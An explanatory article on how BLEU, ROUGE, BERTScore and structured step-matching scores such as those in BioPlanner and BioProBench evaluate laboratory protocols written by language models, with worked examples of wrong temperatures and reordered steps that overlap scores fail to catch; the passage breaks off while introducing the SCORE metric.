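# Evaluating experimental protocols written by language models: what BLEU and ROUGE miss, and the alternatives

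## Experimental protocols and how BLEU and ROUGE score them

An experimental protocol gives step-by-step instructions for an experiment, including the materials, amounts and conditions it needs. Most protocols are written in ordinary prose and laid out like a recipe, and they can be long. According to *Using semantics for representing experimental protocols*, the protocol for chromatin immunoprecipitation on a microarray, a method for mapping where proteins bind to DNA, has 90 steps and requires over 30 reagents and 10 devices.

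Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write experimental protocols. Having experts evaluate these protocols is slow and expensive, so researchers have borrowed automatic scores from other areas of language processing, mainly BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004). Both count the words and word sequences that a generated protocol shares with a reference protocol, which a human has written or checked. Neither measures whether the biology is correct, so a protocol with a fatal error can score higher than a sound one that uses different words from the reference.

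Misjudging a protocol has practical consequences. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) warn in *BioProBench*, a large collection of protocol tasks for testing language models, that even minor ambiguities can lead to failed experiments, wasted resources or unsafe conditions. O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023), in *BioPlanner*, treat generated protocols as a step towards code for laboratory robots. Automation makes misjudgments more serious because a robot usually cannot fill gaps in the instructions from experience, as a technician often can.

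Researchers also use these scores to support claims about what models can do in biology. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models from early 2025 or before, found BLEU scores below 15% for writing protocols, and concluded that the task was a major challenge for them. That may be right, but if much of the shortfall came from different wording, the models were better at the task than the scores suggest, and anyone who used the scores to decide how much caution a model needs would have chosen too little.

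### What a protocol has to contain

*A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences* (Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho, 2018) provides a checklist of 17 elements of a protocol, based on 530 protocols, the author guidelines of nine journals, and consultation with laboratory scientists. Nine of the elements, such as the title, the licence and the limitations of the method, help a reader find a protocol and decide whether to use it. The other eight are needed to carry it out: the sample, equipment, consumables, reagents, kits, recipes for solutions, software, and the procedure itself.

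Much of their advice concerns small omissions. "Room temperature" should be given in degrees. A centrifugation step needs a time, a temperature and a speed, and the reader has to know whether to keep the pellet at the bottom of the tube or the liquid above it. None of the nine journals' guidelines included consumables, yet the scientists whom Giraldo and colleagues consulted had seen samples contaminate one another because a protocol did not specify filtered pipette tips.

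Two properties of a protocol matter for evaluation, and a protocol can have one without the other. It is technically complete if it includes every step, material, amount and condition needed to do the experiment. It is technically correct if the steps, values and order it gives would achieve the stated aim.

A sound protocol for making 100 ml of 0.9% saline (salt solution) tells the reader to weigh out 0.9 g of sodium chloride, dissolve it in 80 ml of purified water, and add water until the volume reaches 100 ml. If the protocol omits the final volume, it is incomplete. Nothing in it is false, but two people who follow it may end up with different concentrations. If it says 9 g instead of 0.9 g, it is complete but incorrect, and the solution comes out ten times too strong. A checklist can expose the missing volume but not the wrong amount of salt, because it records only whether an amount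 is present.

How much detail a protocol needs depends on its reader. Giraldo and colleagues want "necessary and sufficient information" for others to reproduce the experiment, while O'Donoghue and colleagues assume the reader is a competent laboratory scientist, who does not need to be told to use a clean beaker. Two careful assessors can therefore disagree about whether the same protocol is complete if they have different readers in mind.

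Protocols written by people often leave out necessary details too. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The team could not design a full protocol for any of the experiments from the paper alone. Seventeen experiments needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers or cell density, but ten needed what the team classed as extreme clarification, including how many cells to inject into a mouse. The team then wrote its own protocols and had them peer reviewed, but 67% still needed changes once laboratory work began.

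*Reproducibility2020* notes that published methods usually lack step-by-step protocols that specify every relevant variable. It cites a survey in which nearly half of researchers felt that incomplete descriptions hindered attempts to reproduce methods. Methods sections are shorter than dedicated protocols, so these findings probably exaggerate the faults of a curated protocol collection. They are still a reason to doubt any score that treats the reference as perfect. If the human author forgot the final volume, a model's protocol that includes it gets no credit for it and may score lower because of the extra words.

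### When a reference exists and when it does not

Whether comparison with a reference makes sense depends on the task, and evaluators of protocols face three quite different situations.

Extraction tasks have one right answer. If a model is asked to list every temperature in a finished protocol, or to rewrite the protocol in a more formal notation, the source determines what the output must contain. O'Donoghue and colleagues had GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, convert 100 published protocols into pseudocode, which is written like a computer program but meant for people to read. A laboratory scientist checked each conversion line by line against the original. Fifty-nine needed no edits, and 17 needed changes to more than three lines. The most common fault was missing units. The more serious faults were lost details and failures to explain the composition of materials such as buffers. The scientist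 could identify all of these as errors by comparing them with the source, without debating alternative methods.

When a model writes a protocol from a title or an aim, however, many answers are right and the reference gives only one. For example, a scientist who needs saline can make 100 ml, or make a litre and use only what the experiment requires. O'Donoghue and colleagues observe that the level of detail also varies, as one author may describe a technique in a single line and another in several paragraphs.

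For *BioProBench*, Liu and colleagues gathered 26,933 protocols from six online sources and had a language model build writing tasks from them, with answers drawn strictly from the original text. They scored the tested models' output by its overlap with those answers. Because overlap scores might miss the significance of key terms, they added their own measures for keywords and matching steps, but these also compare the output with the same single text.

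In another task in the collection, a model must put shuffled steps back in order. The original order is almost the only right answer (some steps do not depend on one another, so their order can vary), and the models recovered it exactly about half the time at best. A wrong order is fairly good evidence that a model has misunderstood the procedure. A low BLEU score on a freely written protocol is much weaker evidence, since it could equally come from a sound protocol with a different layout.

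BLEU and ROUGE cannot score a protocol for a new experiment, because there is no reference to compare it with. This limitation matters because new experiments are where a protocol-writing model would be most useful to science. When O'Donoghue and colleagues had GPT-4 compose two new protocols, they relied on a scientist's reading of each. An evaluator could commission an expert to write a reference, but that takes the labour that an automatic score is supposed to save, and it produces only one of many acceptable versions. The alternatives are a rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking the protocol, or an execution check, which tests whether the protocol, once in code, is valid for a given device or simulator.

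### BLEU

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the "bilingual evaluation understudy", a score meant to save developers of translation software from waiting for human graders. The score is based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, so "purified water" is a 2-gram. For each n, BLEU measures precision, the share of n-grams in the generated text (the candidate) that also occur in the reference.

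Plain precision is easy to cheat. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of a candidate that consists of the word "the" seven times, against the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference, and since "the" occurs twice, the clipped precision is 2/7. In symbols, where *g* runs over the distinct n-grams of the candidate and *R* over the references,

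$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(\text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g),\ \max_R \text{count}_R(g)\right)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g)}$$

BLEU sums the numerator and the denominator of this fraction separately over all sentences in the test set before dividing. It then takes the geometric mean of the precisions, normally with equal weights for n from 1 to 4.

Precision alone would favour very short candidates, which have few chances to be wrong, so a brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of any candidate text whose total length *c* is less than the reference length *r*:

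$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \ln p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

In this example, the reference is one step of the saline protocol, "dissolve the salt in 80 ml of purified water", and the candidate is "dissolve the salt in purified water". All six words of the candidate match, as do four of its five 2-grams, two of its four 3-grams and one of its three 4-grams. The geometric mean of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33 is about 0.60. The candidate has six words to the reference's nine, so the brevity penalty is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, and the BLEU score is about 0.37. Leaving out any other three words from the same place would have lowered the score equally, because the formula doesn't account for the fact that these three gave the amount of water.

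Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, the whole score is zero if any one of the four precisions is zero. For this reason, Banerjee and Lavie (2005) warned in *METEOR* that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless. In a five-word instruction, changing the middle word breaks both 4-grams and reduces the score to zero, whether the new word is a harmless synonym or a dangerous mistake. Later variants use smoothing to avoid these zeros, but Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where such accidents average out.

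BLEU works well for comparing entire translation systems. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) reports BLEU's correlation with human judgements of systems in a 2018 evaluation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For translation into English, the correlation was 0.97 or higher for six of seven languages. The exception was Turkish, at 0.66, with only five systems to compare. These figures measure system-level agreement, which is agreement about which system is better on average. A scientist using a protocol needs to know whether that particular protocol is right. That requires item-level agreement, which high system-level agreement does not guarantee.

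### ROUGE

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, adapted the idea to automatic summaries. There the main worry is whether a summary covers the content that human summarisers thought important, so the basic measure is recall: the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the candidate. ROUGE-N is

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{R}\sum_{g \in R} \text{count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{R}\sum_{g \in R} \text{count}_R(g)}$$

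where the matching count is again limited to the number of times that the n-gram occurs in both texts. The saline step has nine words and eight 2-grams. The shortened candidate recovers six of the words and four of the 2-grams, so ROUGE-1 is 0.67 and ROUGE-2 is 0.5.

ROUGE-L does without a fixed n. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. For a reference of *m* words and a candidate of *k* words,

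$$R_{\text{lcs}} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P_{\text{lcs}} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{k}, \qquad F_{\text{lcs}} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R_{\text{lcs}}\,P_{\text{lcs}}}{R_{\text{lcs}} + \beta^2 P_{\text{lcs}}}$$

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. In the saline example, the subsequence is the whole six-word candidate, so recall is 6/9, precision is 6/6, and the ROUGE-L score with β = 1 is 0.8. BLEU gives the same candidate 0.37. Neither score means much without the scores of other candidates on the same reference.

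Lin set β so high for the summarisation contests of the time that only recall mattered. This was reasonable because the contests limited the length of summaries, so nobody could gain by padding. Protocols have no such limit, so if only recall counts, a rambling candidate that mentions every plausible reagent and temperature can outscore a concise one.

Translation and summarisation also suit BLEU and ROUGE better than protocol writing does, because both start from a source text that fixes most of the content. The wording can still vary, so test sets often include several references. Banerjee and Lavie, for instance, used four human translations of every sentence. When a model writes a protocol from an aim, the content can vary too, and a benchmark such as *BioProBench* provides only one of the acceptable methods as a reference.

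### METEOR and BERTScore

Two later scores match words less strictly. METEOR, by Banerjee and Lavie, pairs words that are identical, share a stem or are synonyms. It weights recall far more heavily than precision and reduces the score by up to half when the matched words are in scattered fragments. On Chinese-to-English translation, its scores for whole systems had a correlation of 0.964 with human judgments, compared with 0.817 for BLEU, but the correlation for individual translations was only 0.331.

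BERTScore, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to turn each word or word fragment into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. It pairs each vector with the most similar one in the other text, then averages the similarities to give a precision, a recall and a combined score. Zhang and colleagues motivate the metric with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars".

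Either score should penalize a protocol less than BLEU does for using "spin" where the reference has "centrifuge". But both still need a reference, and neither can detect when a different method would have worked just as well. O'Donoghue and colleagues also suspect that BERTScore, like BLEU, may miss small differences, such as in the order of actions or the relation between substances. It could plausibly miss differences in numbers too, because amounts such as 0.9 g and 9 g occur in very similar sentences, and a model that learns its vectors from context won't necessarily place them far apart.

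## A worked example of errors that word overlap misses

One instruction from a routine procedure for growing bacteria shows how BLEU and ROUGE can rank a wrong protocol above a right one. The reference reads "add 500 µl of lb broth and incubate at 37 °c for 60 min". LB broth is a standard nutrient liquid, 500 µl (microlitres) is half a millilitre, and 37 °C suits *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium. The instruction is in lower case, and splitting it at the spaces gives 14 tokens, the units that the scores count.

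Candidate A copies the reference but changes 37 °C to 4 °C. *E. coli* practically stops growing at 4 °C, the temperature of a refrigerator, so the step fails. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same change to illustrate the errors they planted in sound protocols. Their paper, *LabCompiler*, presents a system that repairs protocols before a laboratory runs them.

Candidate B has 17 tokens: "pipette 0.5 ml lb medium into the tube then keep it at 37 °c for one hour". LB medium is another name for LB broth, and the volume and time are the same as in the reference. A technician would do the same thing with either text.

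### The calculation

The wrong number in candidate A appears in one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. All of A's other n-grams match the reference. Candidate B shares only five words with the reference: "lb", "at", "37", "°c" and "for". The last four are consecutive in both texts, which gives B three matching 2-grams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram.

| | Candidate A (wrong temperature) | Candidate B (correct, reworded) |
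|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams | 13 of 14 | 5 of 17 |
| Matching 2-grams | 11 of 13 | 3 of 16 |
| Matching 3-grams | 9 of 12 | 2 of 15 |
| Matching 4-grams | 7 of 11 | 1 of 14 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.93 | 0.32 |

Neither candidate is shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 for both and BLEU is simply the geometric mean of the four fractions:

$$\text{A: } \left(\tfrac{13}{14}\cdot\tfrac{11}{13}\cdot\tfrac{9}{12}\cdot\tfrac{7}{11}\right)^{1/4} = 0.375^{1/4} \approx 0.78$$

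$$\text{B: } \left(\tfrac{5}{17}\cdot\tfrac{3}{16}\cdot\tfrac{2}{15}\cdot\tfrac{1}{14}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.000525^{1/4} \approx 0.15$$

For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence has 13 tokens for A and 5 for B. A's precision and recall are both 13/14. B has a precision of 5/17 and a recall of 5/14, and weighting them equally gives a combined score of 10/31, or 0.32.

The failed experiment therefore gets about five times the BLEU score of the sound one. B's score also depends on a single shared 4-gram. If B ended "keep it for one hour at 37 °c", it would lose that 4-gram and its BLEU score would be zero. *Natural Language Generation for Electronic Health Records* (2018) describes the same problem in short medical notes, where two sentences about similar conditions scored zero because they had no 3-gram in common.

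The size of an error makes no difference to either score. Changing 37 to 38, which would hardly affect the bacteria, lowers both scores exactly as much as changing it to 4.

In a reworded candidate, an error may not lower the scores. Changing 0.5 ml to 50 ml in B would leave both scores the same, because "0.5" does not match the reference either. Changing it to 500 ml, a thousand times too much, would raise the scores to 0.16 for BLEU and 0.39 for ROUGE-L, because the token "500" occurs in the reference.

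*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) tested for this kind of failure in translation by checking whether each score ranked a correct translation above an incorrect one. In one example, the reference has "100 feet", the correct translation "30.5 metres" and the incorrect one "100 metres". Results run from −1, if the score never ranks the correct translation first, to 1, if it always does. On the tests of wrong numbers, units, dates and names, along with nonsense words, BLEU averaged −0.42, which means it chose the correct translation about 29% of the time, worse than chance. The tests were designed to be hard, so this result is weak evidence of how BLEU performs on ordinary translations.

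### How other errors move the scores

The next table applies six errors to the same 14-token reference, one at a time.

| Change to the reference | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| "remove" for "add" | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| "ml" for "µl" | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| "4" for "37" | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| "an appropriate amount" for "500 µl" | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Incubation before the broth goes in | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Incubation left out | 0.26 | 0.60 |

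The first three errors each replace one token. ROUGE-L is the same for all of them, but BLEU varies with the token's position, since a word at the edge of the text belongs to fewer n-grams than one in the middle. As a result, the mistake that reverses the instruction lowers BLEU the least. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) similarly points out that adding a few negative words to a summary can reverse its meaning and still leave a high BLEU or ROUGE score.

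"An appropriate amount" makes the instruction incomplete. It lowers the scores more than a wrong unit does, but only because it replaces two tokens with three. A correct phrase of the same length, such as "half a millilitre", would get the same scores.

With the two halves of the instruction swapped, the candidate now puts incubation before adding the broth. All 14 words still match, and most of the n-grams survive inside each half, so BLEU is 0.80 and ROUGE-1 would be 1. ROUGE-L falls to 0.50 because it counts only words in the same order. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* that ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore often give high scores for shared words even when the actions are out of order. This example supports their objection for BLEU and ROUGE-1, but ROUGE-L does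 respond to order when a candidate is nearly a copy.

Word-overlap scores may change little when a protocol's steps are reordered if the protocol shares few long word sequences with the reference. Geiger, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions*, randomly shuffled the steps of instructions that language models had written for making clothes. BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all showed no meaningful difference between the originals and the nonsensical shuffled versions, probably because even the originals had few long sequences in common with the references.

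Leaving out the incubation lowers BLEU the most. Every remaining n-gram matches, but the candidate has 6 tokens to the reference's 14, so the brevity penalty is e^(−1.33), or 0.26. This penalty depends only on length, not on whether the missing words matter. A candidate that dropped eight unnecessary words from a wordy 14-token reference would receive the same penalty.

Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found the same confusion on a larger scale in *WorkflowPerturb*. They took 4,973 step-by-step workflows, mostly for household and how-to tasks, and had language models delete, merge or harmlessly reword 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps. As the share of altered steps rose from 10% to 50%, BLEU and a closely related metric fell by between a third and a half of the full scale for all three kinds of change. From the drop alone, an engineer could not have told whether a workflow had lost steps or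 had only been reworded.

### Why length hides an error

Real protocols are much longer than 14 tokens. The 100 protocols that O'Donoghue and colleagues collected for *BioPlanner* average 641 tokens and 12.5 steps, with about 53 tokens per step. The table below assumes a 641-token candidate that is identical to the reference except for changes away from the ends of the text.

| Change in a 641-token protocol | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L (F1) |
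|---|---|---|
| One wrong token | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Ten harmless synonyms, far apart | 0.961 | 0.984 |
| Two neighbouring steps swapped | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| One step deleted | 0.911 | 0.957 |

A wrong incubation temperature now lowers the BLEU score by only 0.004. The general rule is easy to derive. In a text of *N* tokens, one wrong token breaks one of roughly *N* 1-grams, two of the 2-grams, three of the 3-grams and four of the 4-grams, so the geometric mean falls by about

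$$\frac{1+2+3+4}{4N} = \frac{2.5}{N}$$

Writing "spin" for "centrifuge" ten times lowers the score about ten times as much as the fatal error does. BLEU also pools its counts over the whole test set, so for 100 protocols of this length, a single wrong temperature lowers the overall score by about 0.00004, far less than any difference a researcher would report between two models.

### Small details and different levels of detail

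O'Donoghue and colleagues give two reasons why protocols are hard to evaluate, and the calculations above quantify both. The first is that a slight change in the instructions can lead to a very different outcome, as in Candidate A. Not every detail is so important, and incubating for 65 minutes instead of 60 will usually do no harm. BLEU and ROUGE don't account for which details decide the outcome, so they penalize errors in all of them equally.

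Their second reason is that equally correct protocols differ in their level of detail. Overlap scores are low for such protocols even in the most favourable case, where the longer text contains the shorter one word for word. If the reference describes a technique in 10 words and the candidate in 100, the four n-gram precisions are at best 10/100, 9/99, 8/98 and 7/97, and BLEU is about 0.09. If the lengths are reversed, every n-gram of the candidate matches, but the brevity penalty is e^(−9) and BLEU is about 0.0001. ROUGE-L is 0.18 in both cases.

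An evaluator cannot easily avoid both mistakes by changing the BLEU score required to accept a protocol. Candidate A already scores 0.78, and one wrong token in a long protocol would still give a score of 0.996, so a threshold that caught small errors would have to be close to 1. That threshold would reject practically every protocol that a competent author had written independently. A lower one would accept some of those protocols, along with nearly every near-copy that has a fatal error.

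An evaluator can reduce the second problem by telling the model how much detail to give, or by making it choose from a fixed list of actions, as O'Donoghue and colleagues do, but neither method helps with the first problem.

### Repairs to overlap scores

Suppose an evaluator adds a second reference, "transfer 0.5 ml lb medium to the tube and hold at 37 °c for one hour". Candidate B's BLEU score rises from 0.15 to 0.46, while Candidate A's stays at 0.78. BLEU gives credit for an n-gram that occurs in any of the references, so adding a reference can raise the score of a sound candidate but can almost never lower the score of a bad one.

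Using more than one reference can even create a new kind of error. Suppose one reference reads "thaw the sample at 4 °c for 12 hours" and another reads "thaw the sample at 25 °c for 1 hour". Both are reasonable. The candidate "thaw the sample at 25 °c for 12 hours" leaves the sample at room temperature for half a day, but its BLEU score is 0.96 because all but one of its n-grams appear in one reference or the other.

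Writing down every acceptable version is also impractical. The 22 sewing patterns that Geiger and colleagues studied had an average of 1,709 valid assembly orders each. The skirts had fewer than four each, but the shirts and tops averaged over 5,000. Geiger and colleagues had to write rules to generate the orders automatically, and those rules covered only the order of the steps, not variation in wording. Laboratory protocols may allow fewer orders than a shirt pattern, since many steps depend on the one before, but they also allow different amounts, reagents and equipment.

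A program could make tokens number-aware by converting all quantities to common units before scoring, so that "0.5 ml" becomes "500 µl" and "one hour" becomes "60 min". Candidate B's scores then rise to 0.33 on BLEU and 0.58 on ROUGE-L. Writing 500 ml in B would now lower its BLEU score slightly, to 0.30, instead of raising it. This conversion seems worth doing when reporting overlap scores for protocols, because it removes an unjustified penalty for writing the same quantity in different units.

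It leaves candidate A where it was, however. Joining each number to its unit, so that "37 °c" is a single token, only lowers A's score from 0.78 to 0.74. To give the temperature more weight than any other word, the evaluator has to extract the values and compare them separately, and the result is no longer really an overlap score.

Comparing embeddings, the word vectors that BERTScore uses, should help a metric match words with similar meanings, such as "medium" and "broth" or "pipette" and "add". Some structured scores also use embeddings to match whole steps. In the *ACES* tests of wrong numbers, units and similar errors, however, BERTScore averaged −0.06, which was far better than BLEU but slightly worse than chance.

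*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on financial sentences. Given the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", a model should place "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" closer to the question than the same sentence with 5%. The models did so 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They also treated 8% and 0.08 differently, so a score based on embeddings may also fail to treat 0.5 ml and 500 µl as the same volume. The test is harder than comparing a protocol with its reference, because the model has to work out that 20 is more than 15, but the results suggest that embeddings carry only weak information about the size of a number.

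Some versions of BERTScore give rare words more weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that weights each reference word's best match by the word's inverse document frequency, which is higher for words that occur in fewer texts. An unusual reagent would therefore count for more than "the". But rarity is a poor guide to importance in a protocol, because "37" is one of the most common numbers in biology and would get little extra weight.

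BERTScore also handles missing text poorly. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, found that BERTScore misjudged truncated summaries. In the workflow tests by Kanda and colleagues, BERTScore rose from 0.68 with 30% of the steps missing to 0.72 with half of them missing, partly because their version compared only as many steps as the shorter workflow had.

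Training a score on human ratings works better. The best such score in *ACES*, based on a large language model, reached 0.71 on the tests where BLEU had −0.42, meaning it ranked the correct translation higher about 86% of the time. Results varied widely between scores, though, and a second round of *ACES* (2023) again found poor performance on these errors overall. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) found that COMET, another score trained on ratings, was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names, and that extra training on artificial examples did not fully fix this.

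Trained scores are also influenced by shared words. When Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou replaced a word copied from the reference with a correct synonym, scores that used a reference did clearly worse at picking the right translation, while those that used only the source text were barely affected. A protocol written from an aim has no source text, so its evaluators can't use source-only scores to avoid this problem.

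Researchers still use both kinds of score for the values that matter most. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) score parameter values with BLEU and an embedding similarity in *ProtoAct*, a system that turns cell-culture protocols into robot actions. BLEU is an odd choice because a value such as "37 °c" has only two tokens, and so no 3-grams or 4-grams to count.

### Constructed errors and real ones

The examples in this section show that overlap scores can rank a failed protocol above a sound one. They don't show how often this happens, because every candidate was chosen to illustrate the problem. A model that writes a protocol from a title will seldom reproduce the reference with one wrong number, though this is more likely when a model edits or reformats an existing protocol. *ACES* and *WorkflowPerturb* also rely mostly on constructed errors, although Kanda and colleagues took their three error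 types from more than two years of running a real system. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, warns that artificial errors rarely match those that real summarisation models make.

Freely written protocols probably look more like candidate B, with different wording throughout and perhaps some errors. B's BLEU score of 0.15 is close to the highest score that Liu and colleagues reported in *BioProBench*, though scores for one sentence and for a whole collection are not strictly comparable. Both a sound protocol and a useless one could score in that range. Experts would need to judge protocols written by models to find out which is more common.

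## Scores that compare steps, actions and parameters with a reference protocol

A structured score splits a protocol into parts before comparing it with a reference protocol. The usual parts are actions, the objects they act on, and parameters such as amounts, temperatures and times. The instruction from the worked example, to add 500 µl of LB broth and incubate at 37 °C for 60 minutes, becomes two steps:

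| Action | Objects | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| add | LB broth | 500 µl |
| incubate | cells | 37 °C, 60 min |

With the text in this form, a program can compare two temperatures regardless of the words around them. The designs published so far make surprisingly little use of this.

### Rebuilding a protocol from a list of functions

O'Donoghue and colleagues took the idea for *BioPlanner* from robot planning, where a controller chooses from a closed set of allowed actions. A "teacher" model, GPT-4, reads a full protocol and defines a set of functions for it, each with named arguments. A function for centrifuging might take a speed and a time. GPT-4 then rewrites the protocol as pseudocode that uses only those functions. A program returns the pseudocode for correction if it is not valid Python, a function has no arguments or a number has no unit. The average protocol needed about 10 functions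 and 17 lines of pseudocode.

A "student" model gets the title, a short description and the list of functions, and has to write the pseudocode by choosing functions from that list. It can't lose marks for writing "spin" where the reference has "centrifuge", because the list contains only one of them.

Precision is the share of the student's function calls that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's calls that the student made. Repeated calls count separately. Since neither measure depends on order, O'Donoghue and colleagues added the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other. They divide it by *N*, the number of function calls in the reference:

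$$L_{dn} = \frac{L_d}{N}$$

The normalised distance is 0 for a perfect copy and can exceed 1 for a sequence much longer than the reference. Suppose the reference sequence is add, incubate, centrifuge, remove, resuspend. If the student puts centrifuge before incubate, its precision and recall are still perfect, but correcting the order takes two substitutions, so the normalised distance is 2/5, or 0.4.

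GPT-4 was also the better of the two students that O'Donoghue and colleagues tested in 2023, with a precision of 91.9%, a recall of 90.8% and a distance of 0.396. But the teacher had tended to define the functions in the order in which the protocol used them, so much of the answer could be read from the order of the list. When they shuffled the list, the distance rose to 0.722, while precision barely changed, at 92.6%. The new distance is a rough figure, with a standard deviation of 0.31 over five runs, but shuffling also increased the distance in the other three comparisons, two of which used the older GPT-3.5.

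Precision alone would not have shown this, and would have ranked GPT-3.5 (93.4% with the unshuffled list) above GPT-4. However, the edit distance penalizes swapping two independent steps, such as preparing two buffers, as much as swapping two steps that depend on each other.

*BioPlanner* evaluates parameters less well than actions. For each correctly chosen function, O'Donoghue and colleagues check the argument names, then compare the argument values using BLEU and the similarity of embeddings from SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text. With the unshuffled list, GPT-4's values scored 0.12 on BLEU and 0.83 on embedding similarity. Both methods handle numbers badly, so a reader can't tell from either score how many of the temperatures were right.

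A closed list also needs to have only one name for each action. In a separate task, O'Donoghue and colleagues mixed a protocol's own functions with functions from other protocols and had the model pick out the ones the protocol needed. GPT-4's precision was 49% when the extra functions came from random protocols and 33% when they came from the most similar ones. Some of these errors may only be differences in naming. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that "Mix" and "MixSubstance" mean the same thing, but a model that picks the one from the wrong protocol is marked wrong.

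GPT-4 wrote the first versions of the references, and a scientist had to correct 41 of its 100 conversions. Those 41 needed 11.8 line edits on average, but 24 of them needed three or fewer, so the other 17 must have averaged about 25 each. An evaluator who skipped the human check would therefore get mostly good references and a few very bad ones, probably for the longest protocols.

### Matching keywords and whole steps

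*BioProBench*, by Liu and colleagues, compares protocols in ordinary prose, so the tested model does not need a list of functions. They revised the benchmark in January 2026 and published it at a machine learning conference later that year with the subtitle *A Corpus and Benchmark for Biological Protocol Reasoning in Autonomous Science*. It scores generated protocols with BLEU, ROUGE and two measures of its own.

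One score compares up to 64 keywords that the program KeyBERT extracts from each text. It consists of the precision and recall of the generated protocol's keywords, measured against those of the reference. This should show whether the protocol mentions the right reagents and equipment, but not how much of a reagent it uses or when.

The ten general-purpose models tested had keyword recall of 27% to 35% but precision of only 14% to 22%. Both measures use the same count of shared keywords, so the lower precision means that the generated protocols contained more keywords than the references. The most likely reason is that the generated protocols were longer.

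The other measure compares whole steps. An embedding model turns each step into a vector, and a program calculates the cosine similarity of every generated step to every reference step. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Step recall is the share of reference steps with at least one generated step at a similarity of 0.7 or more:

$$\text{step recall} = \frac{\left|\{s \in S_{\text{ref}} : \max_{s' \in S_{\text{gen}}} \cos(s, s') \ge 0.7\}\right|}{|S_{\text{ref}}|}$$

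Step precision is the same calculation in the other direction: the share of generated steps that resemble some reference step.

Because a step can match any step in the other text, order has no effect on either measure. The reference protocol with its steps reversed would score 100% on both. A single generated step can also match several reference steps, so a protocol that washes the cells once may get credit for three washes. Any step that passes the threshold gets full credit. "Incubate at 4 °C for 60 min" would almost certainly match "incubate at 37 °C for 60 min" and so lose no credit for the wrong temperature, whereas BLEU would lower the score.

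Liu and colleagues report that, in their tests, a threshold of 0.7 reliably separated relevant steps from irrelevant ones. That may well be true, but a relevant step can still contain an error, such as the wrong incubation temperature.

The best step recall was 43%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and step precision ranged from 21% to 32% among the general models. Liu and colleagues conclude that models omit or misrender over half of the essential steps and often add irrelevant ones. The scores don't support such a strong claim, because every reference step counts as essential and a sound step from a different method fails to match, just as a useless one does. Matching can also fail when a model writes three separate steps for actions that the reference combines into one, since none of the three may be similar enough to the combined step.

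The strength of this objection depends on what the models were given. Liu and colleagues describe the task as "content assembly, not de novo creation", with every necessary step present in the model's context. If so, the model has little reason to use a different method, and low step recall is a real failure. But their printed sample task has only a question, a role and formatting instructions, with no source steps. A model given only that has to choose its own method.

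Step matching seems less sensitive to presentation than BLEU. When Liu and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro's BLEU score fell by a third, from 7.1 to 4.8 out of 100, while its step recall fell only from 37.0% to 35.8%. The simplest explanation is that the model described much the same steps in different words, though nobody checked whether the protocols had become worse.

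### How SCORE works

The most elaborate of these designs is SCORE ("structured component-based reward"), which Sun and colleagues developed to evaluate protocols and to train Thoth, a protocol-writing model. The model under test must produce its reasoning, a structured outline, the protocol in prose and a safety note, in that order. Each step in the outline has exactly one action, a list of objects and a list of parameters, as in the table at the start of this section.

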